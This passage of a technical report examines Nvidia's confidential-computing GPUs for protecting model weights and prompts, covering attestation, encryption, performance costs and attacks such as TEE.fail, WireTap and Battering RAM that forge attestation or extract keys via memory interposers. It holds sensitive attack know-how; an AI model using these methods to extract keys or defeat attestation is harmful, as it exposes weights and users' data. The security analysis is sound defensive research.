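Earlier designs for protected GPUs include Graviton (2018), which changed the part of the GPU that processes commands. Its inventors could test it only by emulation because Nvidia's hardware is proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes Nvidia's protected GPU as the first commercial one. The researchers reconstructed from the outside much of what Nvidia has left undocumented.

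Unlike Graphcore's IPU, an H100 can't provide this protection alone. The operator has to assign it to a confidential virtual machine on a server CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The GPU's driver runs inside that virtual machine and fully controls the GPU, so an intruder in the virtual machine can also access any data on the GPU.

### From power-on to the first token

Suppose a company wants to serve its model on a rented H100. The cloud provider switches on confidential mode, which takes effect the next time the GPU resets.

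The GPU contains several small processors that manage it, each with its own firmware. When the GPU starts, code in permanent memory checks Nvidia's signature on the first processor's firmware, and each stage then checks the next. Some servers have a separate security chip that also checks the first stage. The firmware for the GPU System Processor, which runs most of the GPU's management, comes with the driver. The driver passes this firmware to the GPU through memory that the host can alter, but the GPU copies it before checking the signature, so the host can't swap the code after the check.

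On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can read the control registers and the GPU's memory over PCIe, the connection between a CPU and its devices. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks most of this access, and most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host can't read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the GPU also disables its debugging port and gives the server's remote-management controller only basic information about the card's health.

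Next, the driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own private number. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the public values. On an H100, the driver and firmware derive 44 keys from this secret: six for the GPU System Processor, six for a security processor called SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. Most of these keys protect one type of traffic in one direction.

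The virtual machine now has to check that it is connected to a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware. At the factory, Nvidia burned a unique private key into the chip's fuses, where no outside software can read it. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs attestation reports. The check has four steps:

1. A verifier program in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number.
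2. The GPU returns a signed report with the random number and 64 measurement records, which cover its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

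Attestation takes little time and normally happens only once, when the workload starts. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest an H200 GPU and an Intel confidential virtual machine together. The verifier ran on the same server and skipped some checks it did not yet support, so a real deployment would probably take somewhat longer.

The GPU doesn't force anyone to perform the check. According to NVIDIA (2025), the driver blocks work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set. The attestation software normally sets it, but a user can also do so by hand. The model's owner relies instead on key release, which here requires valid evidence from both chips. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine's software, including the GPU driver and the verifier, and the GPU's report covers the GPU. Both reports have to come from the same machine, and TEE.fail,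 the subject of the next section, shows how to fake this.

The inference engine uses the key to decrypt the weights in the virtual machine's private memory. The GPU can't read that memory, because the CPU blocks all devices from accessing it by default. The driver therefore encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in what Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, a shared buffer outside the private memory. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the GPU's protected region.

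The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a short authentication code to each message. The receiver checks this code, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one bit. The two sides also keep matching counts of the messages they have sent and mix the count into the encryption. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the GPU rejects it because the count no longer matches.

The GPU then computes on unencrypted data at its normal speed. Once its compute units have used the protected region, the hardware stops them from accessing any memory outside it, so a program can't write the weights to an unprotected area by mistake. Results go back encrypted through the shared buffers. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access it again.

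### Encryption and access control

The weights have passed through several places by now, and the hardware protects them differently in each.

| Place | Protection with an H100 |
|---|---|
| Storage and network | Encryption with the model owner's key |
| Confidential virtual machine's memory | Encryption by the CPU, plus access control |
| Shared buffers and PCIe link | Encryption with session keys; the host can read the ciphertext |
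| The GPU's own memory | Access control only |
| NVLink connections between GPUs | No encryption |

Sources disagree about whether data in the GPU's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their paper measures speed and doesn't test any security property. Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100's security, state that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them.

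An H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the processor. To read the data directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside without destroying them. Nvidia's design does not aim to defend against sophisticated physical attacks of this kind, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That difficulty is less reassuring against attackers at the top of RAND's scale than against criminals, because a state can afford to ruin a few GPUs.

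By contrast, Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips are outside the package, encrypts the data it exchanges with those chips.

### What Blackwell changed

NVLink is Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs. Large models need it because tensor parallelism makes GPUs exchange results at every layer. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, the operator assigns all eight GPUs of a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but Nvidia left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, so someone with physical access could tap these links and read or alter the traffic.

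Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, but the feature became available later than the chips. In August 2025, Nvidia's software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, and the GPU couldn't yet replace its session keys while running. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported eight-GPU B200 systems working with a newer driver. In a 2026 blog post, Nvidia lists support for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers.

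Blackwell is also meant to remove the bounce buffers between the CPU and the GPU. Under the TDISP industry standard, the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation before giving the GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory. The chips at both ends of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic, so software doesn't have to copy and encrypt the data first. Both the CPU and the GPU must support the standard, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

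This part was still mostly a plan in mid-2026. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's 590 driver used shared buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June that the hardware and driver support was not yet available for their system.

It is less clear what a customer can protect in rack-scale systems, which join dozens of GPUs from many servers through NVLink. Nvidia's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, includes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, among the supported platforms, but links to a separate list for the exact combinations of GPU, CPU and deployment. Nertney and Mandakolathur cover at most eight GPUs and name only Intel and AMD processors, whereas Nvidia's GB200 racks use its own Arm-based Grace CPU. In a forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*,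 a reply describes missing support as specific to the GB10, a small chip that also combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU, but this doesn't confirm support on the GB200. These sources don't establish that a customer could run a whole rack as one TEE in December 2026.

### An outside analysis of the H100

Nvidia publishes the source code of some drivers and of its attestation tools, but not of the GPU's firmware or the CUDA driver that inference engines use to send work to the GPU, so Gu and colleagues had to infer a good deal. They added logging to the open drivers, replaced the encryption library OpenSSL with a version that recorded every call, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but its software let them assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine.

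Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall. A program acting as a hostile host tried to read the GPU's main register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and only 1,042 reads returned a value. Nvidia has documented few of these registers, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones that stay readable are harmless. They asked the company to explain them.

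They then identified six routes data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for anything the host could read or change.

The driver sends management commands to the GPU through queues in shared memory. It encrypts the contents of each command, but not the headers or the pointers that mark which command comes next. An attacker can find the queues through a table of their addresses. The table begins with its own address, so a program on the host can find it just by checking whether each 4,096-byte page of memory starts with that page's address. The headers can reveal what type of command is in progress. An attacker who changes the pointers may be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, although not to write new ones.

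Memory erasure has a similar gap. When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it. The host can read these commands but can't change them undetected. SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt, so it sends its completion signal unprotected. An attacker could fake this signal, and the driver might then treat the memory as clean before it has been overwritten.

The other findings are less serious. Management transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer can estimate a transfer's size from its duration. The host can also see when the GPU logs a memory error. Another queue that sets up work for the GPU has unprotected pointers, but the GPU checks a signature on the commands themselves.

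None of these findings exposed weights or prompts. But weights and prompts travel by the sixth route, through the closed CUDA driver, where Gu and colleagues could not trace them. They saw the driver fetch the right kinds of keys and call OpenSSL, but had to speculate about the rest. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the virtual machine and counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes during the copy, so the GPU did encrypt the data, at least in that direction. This doesn't show whether the driver always handles its keys and message counts correctly.

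Because the firmware is closed, Gu and colleagues also could not determine which of the GPU's processors sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation report. An Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents give different answers. The researchers thought this made no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But the closed firmware also prevents outsiders from auditing the code that produces the evidence on which key release depends. If Nvidia signed flawed firmware, the GPU would report the expected measurements and pass attestation. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia.

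### Why loading slows more than generation

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from moving data and commands, and running a model that is already in the GPU's memory requires moving little of either.

Consider a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, or 70 gigabytes, on one B200 GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 51.6 gigabytes a second without confidential mode. With it, they measured about 10 in one test and 3.5 in another. At these speeds, loading the model takes

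- 70 ÷ 51.6 ≈ 1.4 seconds without confidential mode, and
- 70 ÷ 10 = 7 seconds with it, or 20 seconds at the lower speed.

The CPU is the bottleneck because it encrypts the data in software, and Nvidia's current driver uses a single core for each GPU. More threads don't help, and with 16 the speed fell to 5.4 gigabytes a second. Eight GPUs can load their shares of a model at the same time because each has its own session.

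Now suppose the model serves 32 users and produces one token for each of them every 20 milliseconds. The weights stay where they are. Only the new tokens have to return to the CPU, and at four bytes each they come to 128 bytes. Encrypting so little data takes a few billionths of a second, plus a fixed setup time of up to 6 microseconds. Sending the GPU a task costs about 12 microseconds more than usual, because the command also passes through an encrypted channel. If the engine sends one task per step, the delay is

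6 + 12 = 18 microseconds, or 0.09% of the 20-millisecond step.

Loading takes five times as long, but it happens only once. Generation is less than 0.1% slower if the engine sends only one task per step. Many engines send far more. Asad and Grunseid estimate that vLLM, which splits its work at every attention layer, sends about 185. In the example, that would add 185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds to each step, making it 11% longer.

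An engine can avoid most of this slowdown with a CUDA graph, a recording of many GPU tasks that it can launch with one command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when a program sent 181 tasks separately, and 1.04 times as long when the program combined them in one graph.

### Measured costs of inference

Nvidia claims in a blog post that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. The company tested a server with B300 GPUs and Intel TDX, running Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, in SGLang. The 14 test settings ranged from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with shorter or longer prompts. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss was 3.9%, and only two settings lost 2% or less, so 96% would describe the results better than 98%. Nvidia also ran the baseline without an SGLang option for sharing memory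 between GPUs. If that option would have made the baseline faster, the real slowdown is somewhat larger.

Asad and Grunseid ran a wider set of tests on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They compared each workload with and without confidential mode on the same machine and disks. They are independent of Nvidia, but they work at a company called Confidential.ai and so may have an interest in the outcome.

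| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| One GPU, Nemotron 120B, which can't overlap its steps | 1.7–2.8% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | About 3% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% |

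The large loss in the first row comes from how SGLang schedules its work. Normally the engine starts the next step while the last step's tokens are still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode the engine has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Nemotron loses little because each of its steps needs the previous step's result, so it never had this overlap. Asad and Grunseid's main fix moves the copy to a separate thread so the engine can carry on.

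Precise timing measurements can reveal secrets, so confidential mode restricts some of the GPU's timers and switches off its performance counters. Software that tries several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest may then keep a slower one. To fix this, Nvidia's engineers changed one such library to read a different clock.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption also slows communication between them, and such fixes don't remove that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured 11% to 18% less bandwidth, although a reply in the forum thread on Blackwell's NVLink had promised encryption at close to full speed, with no loss of performance. The delay for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They put the loss for a typical collective exchange, in which all GPUs combine their results, at 10%, but the speeds they report, 185 gigabytes a second without encryption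 and 156 with it, amount to a 16% loss.

Encryption slows long answers less than short ones. While a model processes a prompt, the GPUs exchange results for all of its tokens at once, which keeps the links busy. During generation, they exchange results for one token per user at a time. A long answer therefore spreads the delay from the prompt over more tokens. In one series of runs, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Splitting the model across fewer GPUs also helps. With four GPUs instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7 kept 94% of its throughput and lost half as much to encryption.

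*EnclaveX* reports much less favourable results. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 GPU with Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens. The throughput overhead was 62.8% for one request at a time and 35.0% for batches of 64. The time between tokens grew by 73.9% and 35.2%, respectively. These numbers don't quite fit together, since a 73.9% increase in the time between tokens should reduce throughput by only about 42%. Perhaps they calculated the throughput overhead relative to the slower run.

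Even so, the performance loss was large. A small model finishes each step quickly, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. Schambach and colleagues also used server software from early 2025. Their result for batches of 64 is close to Asad and Grunseid's for a model of the same size in standard SGLang, although the GPUs are a generation apart. That suggests the software and the size of the model matter more than the GPU. Schambach and colleagues add that in earlier measurements on the H100, the loss also shrank as batches and prompts grew.

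Both sets of good results on Blackwell depended on changes that SGLang's standard version did not yet include. An operator who wanted low overhead in mid-2026 therefore had to run modified code in the inference engine, which runs inside the TEE and has access to the weights.

### Training

GPUs exchange more data in training than in inference because they have to combine their corrections to the weights as well as their results. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s. For a model with 41 billion weights, a training step took 13% longer in a two-byte format (15.8 seconds instead of 13.95) and 24% longer in a one-byte format. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, a step took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

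Large training runs use many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure that case. There is reason to expect a larger slowdown. Ordinarily, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. The data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and from there to the other GPU, so it crosses a slow encrypted link between CPU and GPU twice.

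Suppose each GPU computes for 2 seconds per step and then sends 10 gigabytes to a GPU in another server. At 50 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for a fast network card, the transfer takes 0.2 seconds and the step takes 2.2 seconds. At the encrypted link's 10 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes at least 1 second, so the step takes at least 3 seconds, or 36% longer. Training programs can hide some of this delay by sending data while they compute. But at 3.5 gigabytes a second, the other speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, the transfer would take almost 3 seconds, longer than the computation.

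TDISP could remove much of this delay if both the GPU and the network card supported it. Until then, Nvidia's confidential mode suits inference better than training across servers.

### Nvidia's reference designs

Nvidia also publishes designs for complete systems that combine these parts. One is for AI companies that want to sell a model to customers who won't send their data to an outside service. Nvidia proposes that the AI company deliver its encrypted weights to the customer's own machines. After attestation and key release, the model runs where the customer can't copy the weights and the AI company can't see the data. The customer controls the model's inputs, where its outputs go and what the system logs.

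This depends much more on the hardware than renting a server does. The customer has the machine in its own building and may want the weights, so it could be an attacker with unlimited time and physical access.

A second design brings confidential computing to Kubernetes. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives each pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes manages together, its own small confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the encrypted container images itself, so the host never handles their contents. Nvidia strips the operating system inside to a minimum to give an intruder less to exploit. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for the first general release list H100 and H200 systems among the supported hardware.

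Kubernetes can undo some of this protection. Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrators can use a command to start a program inside a running container, and that this normally works in a confidential virtual machine too. The cloud provider's administrator could then read the weights as a privileged user inside the TEE. *EnclaveX* addresses this by releasing keys to an attested application instead of the whole virtual machine, and by switching off the guest system's functions for copying memory. Nvidia's design includes rules that restrict the infrastructure's requests to the virtual machine, but an operator has to write them strictly enough to forbid such commands.

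Nvidia also lists what the Kubernetes design does not cover. An operator can still refuse to run a workload or stop it at any time. Applications have to secure their own network connections and storage. Attestation confirms that the approved software is running inside the TEE, but Nvidia states that it "doesn't prevent vulnerabilities within the application".

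## TEE.fail: a physical attack on attestation

An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode relies on a server CPU to protect the virtual machine that controls the GPU. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of such servers. They extracted a secret key that an Intel server's attestation reports depend on, then used it to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI software without a TEE.

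### What the attacker needs

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues assume an attacker who has physical access to the server and controls its operating system. They attached an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets an observer record the traffic. It cost under $1,000, using second-hand equipment. They cite a cost of about $170,000 for the earlier attack in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). That attack recorded which memory addresses a program used, whereas TEE.fail records the encrypted data.

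The researchers' device could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels, before TDX will run. They therefore used the operating system to influence where the TEE's data went and when its code ran. This means the attack requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A burglar who can't log in or a remote hacker has only one of these, while the company that runs the server has both.

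### Why repeated values leak

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory with AES-XTS, a deterministic method. With the same key, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program writes a yes-or-no answer to one address five times. At that address, "yes" encrypts to 7A and "no" to D3. An observer without the key sees:

7A, 7A, D3, 7A, D3

The first, second and fourth answers must be the same. If the observer also knows that this program always starts with "yes", perhaps because its source code is public, they can read the whole series. At another address "yes" might encrypt to 19, so the observer can compare only values written to the same address. Randomized encryption would mix a new value into each write, so the series might be 7A, 41, C8, 0E, 92, and the observer could not tell which answers were equal.

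AES-XTS encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. If a block holds a one-byte choice and fixed padding, it has only 256 possible contents, and an observer can build a dictionary of them. A block of eight two-byte model weights has far too many possible contents for that, so the technique is badly suited to reading weights directly. An attacker would do better to look for the keys that protect them.

Nvidia avoided this weakness on the link between the CPU and the GPU by mixing a message count into the encryption. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) calls repeated ciphertext "unacceptable" there because it could give an attacker information. Counting works on the link because messages arrive in order. A CPU reads its memory in any order, so it would have to store a separate counter for each piece of data. If every 64 bytes needed an 8-byte counter, a terabyte of memory would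 need another 125 gigabytes.

Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers used randomized encryption, but for at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version can encrypt a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change also removed protection against attackers who alter memory or restore old contents.

### From repetition to a signing key

A server signs its attestation reports with ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature, the software picks a secret one-time number and uses it in a long calculation. To save time, it first fills a table with intermediate results, then reads the secret number a few bits at a time and looks up the table entry for each piece. With two-bit pieces, the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and the secret number 11 01 00 would lead the software to look up entries 3, 1 and 0.

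By matching repeated ciphertexts, an observer can work out which entries the software picked, and therefore the one-time number. The private key follows from the equation that defines the signature:

s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

Here k is the one-time number and d is the private key. The signature contains r and s, h is a hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can solve for d. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key from a single signing operation.

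Programmers have long known that signing software can leak secrets through its timing, so they write it to take the same time whatever the secret is. The encryption library OpenSSL does this, but the attack still works because the values it writes to memory depend on the secret, and deterministic encryption reveals when those values repeat.

### What the researchers obtained from Intel and AMD servers

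Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server. Intel certifies one such key for each server, and an Intel program uses it to approve the keys that sign individual reports. Both TDX and Intel's older technology SGX, which protects single programs, rely on it. With this key, they approved a signing key of their own and could then sign any report on any computer. The server was fully updated, and its reports carried Intel's highest trust status.

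*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. According to the post, the researchers also forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification.

A forged report defeats key release because the attacker can copy an approved measurement into it (such as the 13 from the earlier toy example) and add their own public key. The signature is valid, so the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key with the attacker's public key. The attacker also needs the encrypted weights, which whoever runs the storage already has. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can use the attestation key from a Xeon of their own instead of attacking the server the owner rented.

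The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted OpenSSL signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD's newest server processors include Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD added it after other researchers had exploited repeated ciphertexts with software alone, but it doesn't affect an interposer, which reads the data from the wires.

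TEE.fail also describes an attack on Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes share one master key inside SGX. The attackers extracted one node's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key. They did not need to forge a report, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented the attack. Key release for model weights carries a similar risk, because anyone who recovers the TEE's private key can decrypt the key server's message.

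The researchers demonstrated on a non-production instance of BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that runs in TDX, that a dishonest operator could extract the service's secrets and trade ahead of its users. They did not report stealing any model weights, and The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

Chuang and colleagues used a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU or read its memory.

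The verifier's random number proves that a GPU's report is fresh. According to Nertney, Nvidia's attestation service also stores each number for 24 hours and is designed to reject a second request with the same number for the same GPU. But the report was not bound to a particular virtual machine. A dishonest operator could forward the number to a real H100 elsewhere and pass on its report, which would be fresh, correctly signed and accurate for that H100.

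Normally the CPU's report fills this gap, because it covers the software that checks the GPU. Intel's attestation service can check a CPU and a GPU in one request, but it collects independent evidence from each. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's part, the GPU's part no longer shows where the work is running. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, call confidential virtual machines the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's scheme.

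TEE.fail demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX. One test application hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection. A user who trusted the result would have sent prompts to a machine whose operator could read them.

Binding the reports more tightly would only partly help. If GPUs had the unique identities that OpenAI asked for, a report borrowed from someone else's H100 would be useless, because the model's owner could encrypt the weights so that only that H100 could decrypt them. But an attacker who owned the H100 could still connect it to a fake virtual machine. The GPU follows commands from the virtual machine's driver, so the attacker could load the weights and copy them back out. Nvidia's design therefore needs a trustworthy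 CPU report even if the GPU's report is bound to one machine.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public four weeks earlier. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, and several of them also worked on TEE.fail. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

| Attack | Server memory | Use of the interposer | Cost | Affected TEEs |
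|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with older memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the newer generation, which Intel's TDX servers use. Companies now buy these servers for confidential AI, so the problem is not limited to ageing hardware.

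*WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes how the WireTap team extracted cryptographic keys from memory traffic. This took under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's post. The team also used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network, and recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary newcomers as trusted nodes.

Battering RAM, by contrast, interferes with memory. The team's earlier attack, BadRAM (2024), made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new interposer behaves normally while the server starts and carries out its checks. Later, the attacker switches it to redirect requests for protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The researchers say this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (The Hacker News, 2025). On Intel servers, it let them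 freely read and write SGX-protected memory.

Intel offers a partial defence against this on its newer Xeons, a mode that adds an integrity check to encrypted memory. The check can detect altered or misplaced data, but it doesn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because the attacker only observes the data without changing it.

### The vendors' argument about scope

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 among the affected processors, and repeats Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had earlier declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as a vulnerability. It explained, as it had in 2021, that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against replay or alteration. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)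 also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no mitigations.

Nvidia had promised more. In Nertney's 2023 paper, one of the three main goals for the H100's confidential mode was that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code", and the paper excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But it left protecting the virtual machine's memory to the CPU vendors, who had already said publicly that they did not fully protect against such attacks. A buyer who read only Nvidia's paper would have expected a defence that no supplier was providing.

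The CPU vendors have a reasonable case for servers in a large cloud provider's data centre. In their post, the Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google, and calls an interposer attack there "loud", because several people would have to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the results. Rob Stubbs, commenting under a blog post on the attacks, wrote that a CPU can hardly protect a whole machine against physical threats. Doing so would take the tamper-resistant construction of a hardware security module, a sealed device for storing keys.

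Schneier (2025) is more critical in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Nvidia's own division of responsibilities supports him, because the platform operator manages the physical host but is not allowed access to unencrypted weights. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide a route to a server's motherboard, and that the attack leaves no trace. An investigator might find nothing afterwards, so guards would have to notice the attack while it was happening.

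Both positions are easier to judge for a particular use. A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other customers or remote hackers loses little, as long as its key server can identify that provider's machines. An AI company that ships encrypted weights to a customer's building, as in one of Nvidia's reference designs, loses most of the protection it wanted, because the customer has the physical access and operating-system control that the attack requires. Blockchain networks that let anyone run a node have the same problem. For weights that a state wants to steal, RAND's demand for physical protection around the hardware seems justified.

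Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, argued in a passage quoted in the Ritual employee's post that the technology makes "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She rejected the aim of removing the host from the trust boundary altogether. On this view, the technology protects customers when a cloud provider is ordered to disclose their data, but they still have to trust the provider itself.

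An operator may also have easier methods than soldering. In an attack called BadAML, the host gives the virtual machine hardware-description tables that contain small programs. The guest kernel runs these programs with access to all of the virtual machine's memory, including the encrypted part. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD hardware. Intel's firmware for TDX can include the tables in the measurement, but according to Edgeless Systems, Google does not publish signed reference values for them, so a customer can't tell whether the tables are the right ones.

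### Proving where a server is

The most practical remedy is for the key server to check machines more strictly. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking either that a machine is in a known cloud or that its processor is on a list of CPUs in secure locations. A key stolen from a Xeon in a basement would then be useless, because that Xeon would not be on the list. Several blockchain projects have begun to add such checks.

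The large cloud providers support this unevenly, according to the Ritual employee's post. Microsoft's Azure adds its own signature, which shows that a virtual machine is running in Azure, although customers can't fully verify the Microsoft software beneath it. Google publishes the firmware for its TDX machines but adds no such signature to their reports, so the employee could start the same firmware at home and get a report that looked just like one from Google's data centre. Google does sign reports for a more restricted service that runs only containers. Amazon's Nitro has the simplest signature to check but doesn't encrypt memory, so customers have to trust Amazon entirely.

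Intel has published Platform Ownership Endorsement, a standard way for operators to sign for the processors they own. The signature covers an identifier that already appears in every TDX report. If the owner resets the machine's SGX identity, the identifier changes, and reports forged under the old one no longer match a current signature. According to the post, this should let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines as the large ones can, but Intel had not yet released the tools when the post was written.

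These signatures prevent outsiders' machines from obtaining the key, but they don't constrain the operator who issues them, so the operator is again part of the trusted computing base.

Fully fixing the vulnerability requires different memory encryption. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. Programs could mix random data into their secrets before writing them to memory, but the researchers expect software countermeasures to have high overhead. Developers would also have to change code in many places in an inference stack with hundreds of dependencies.

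*SecDDR* (2022), which predates these attacks, proposes new memory modules with their own keys and certificates. At each start, the processor and the module agree on a shared key, which they use to protect the authentication codes that travel with the data. The design is aimed at tampering and replay, so it would do more against Battering RAM than against an observer looking for repeated ciphertexts. It would also add the module's logic to the trusted computing base.

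### Attacks in 2026 that need no interposer

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) obtained AMD's attestation secrets using only software. The researchers attacked EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. A flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware let them run their own code on its security processor. Weak access controls then let them read the VCEK seed, a secret from which the chip derives the key that signs its attestation reports. The derivation also uses the firmware's version number, so someone with the seed can compute the signing key for a newer version than the machine is running. A key server that requires updated firmware would accept a false report signed with that key.

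This attack targets an older generation of AMD processors and does not show that current ones have the same flaws. It weakens the argument that guards and locked doors are enough, because the attacker doesn't have to connect anything to the server. A list of approved CPUs would still exclude an attacker's own Milan server, but not one belonging to a dishonest or compromised cloud provider.

TDXRay, another attack from 2026, targets language models directly. According to Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t, and How to Think About*, researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an Intel TDX virtual machine by watching which parts of the CPU's cache the tokenizer used. A tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, so the location of the lookup can reveal the text even though the table's contents are encrypted. The weights are less exposed to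 this method because the access pattern shows where the engine reads them, not their values.

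## Graphcore's IPU: what a chip designer has to add

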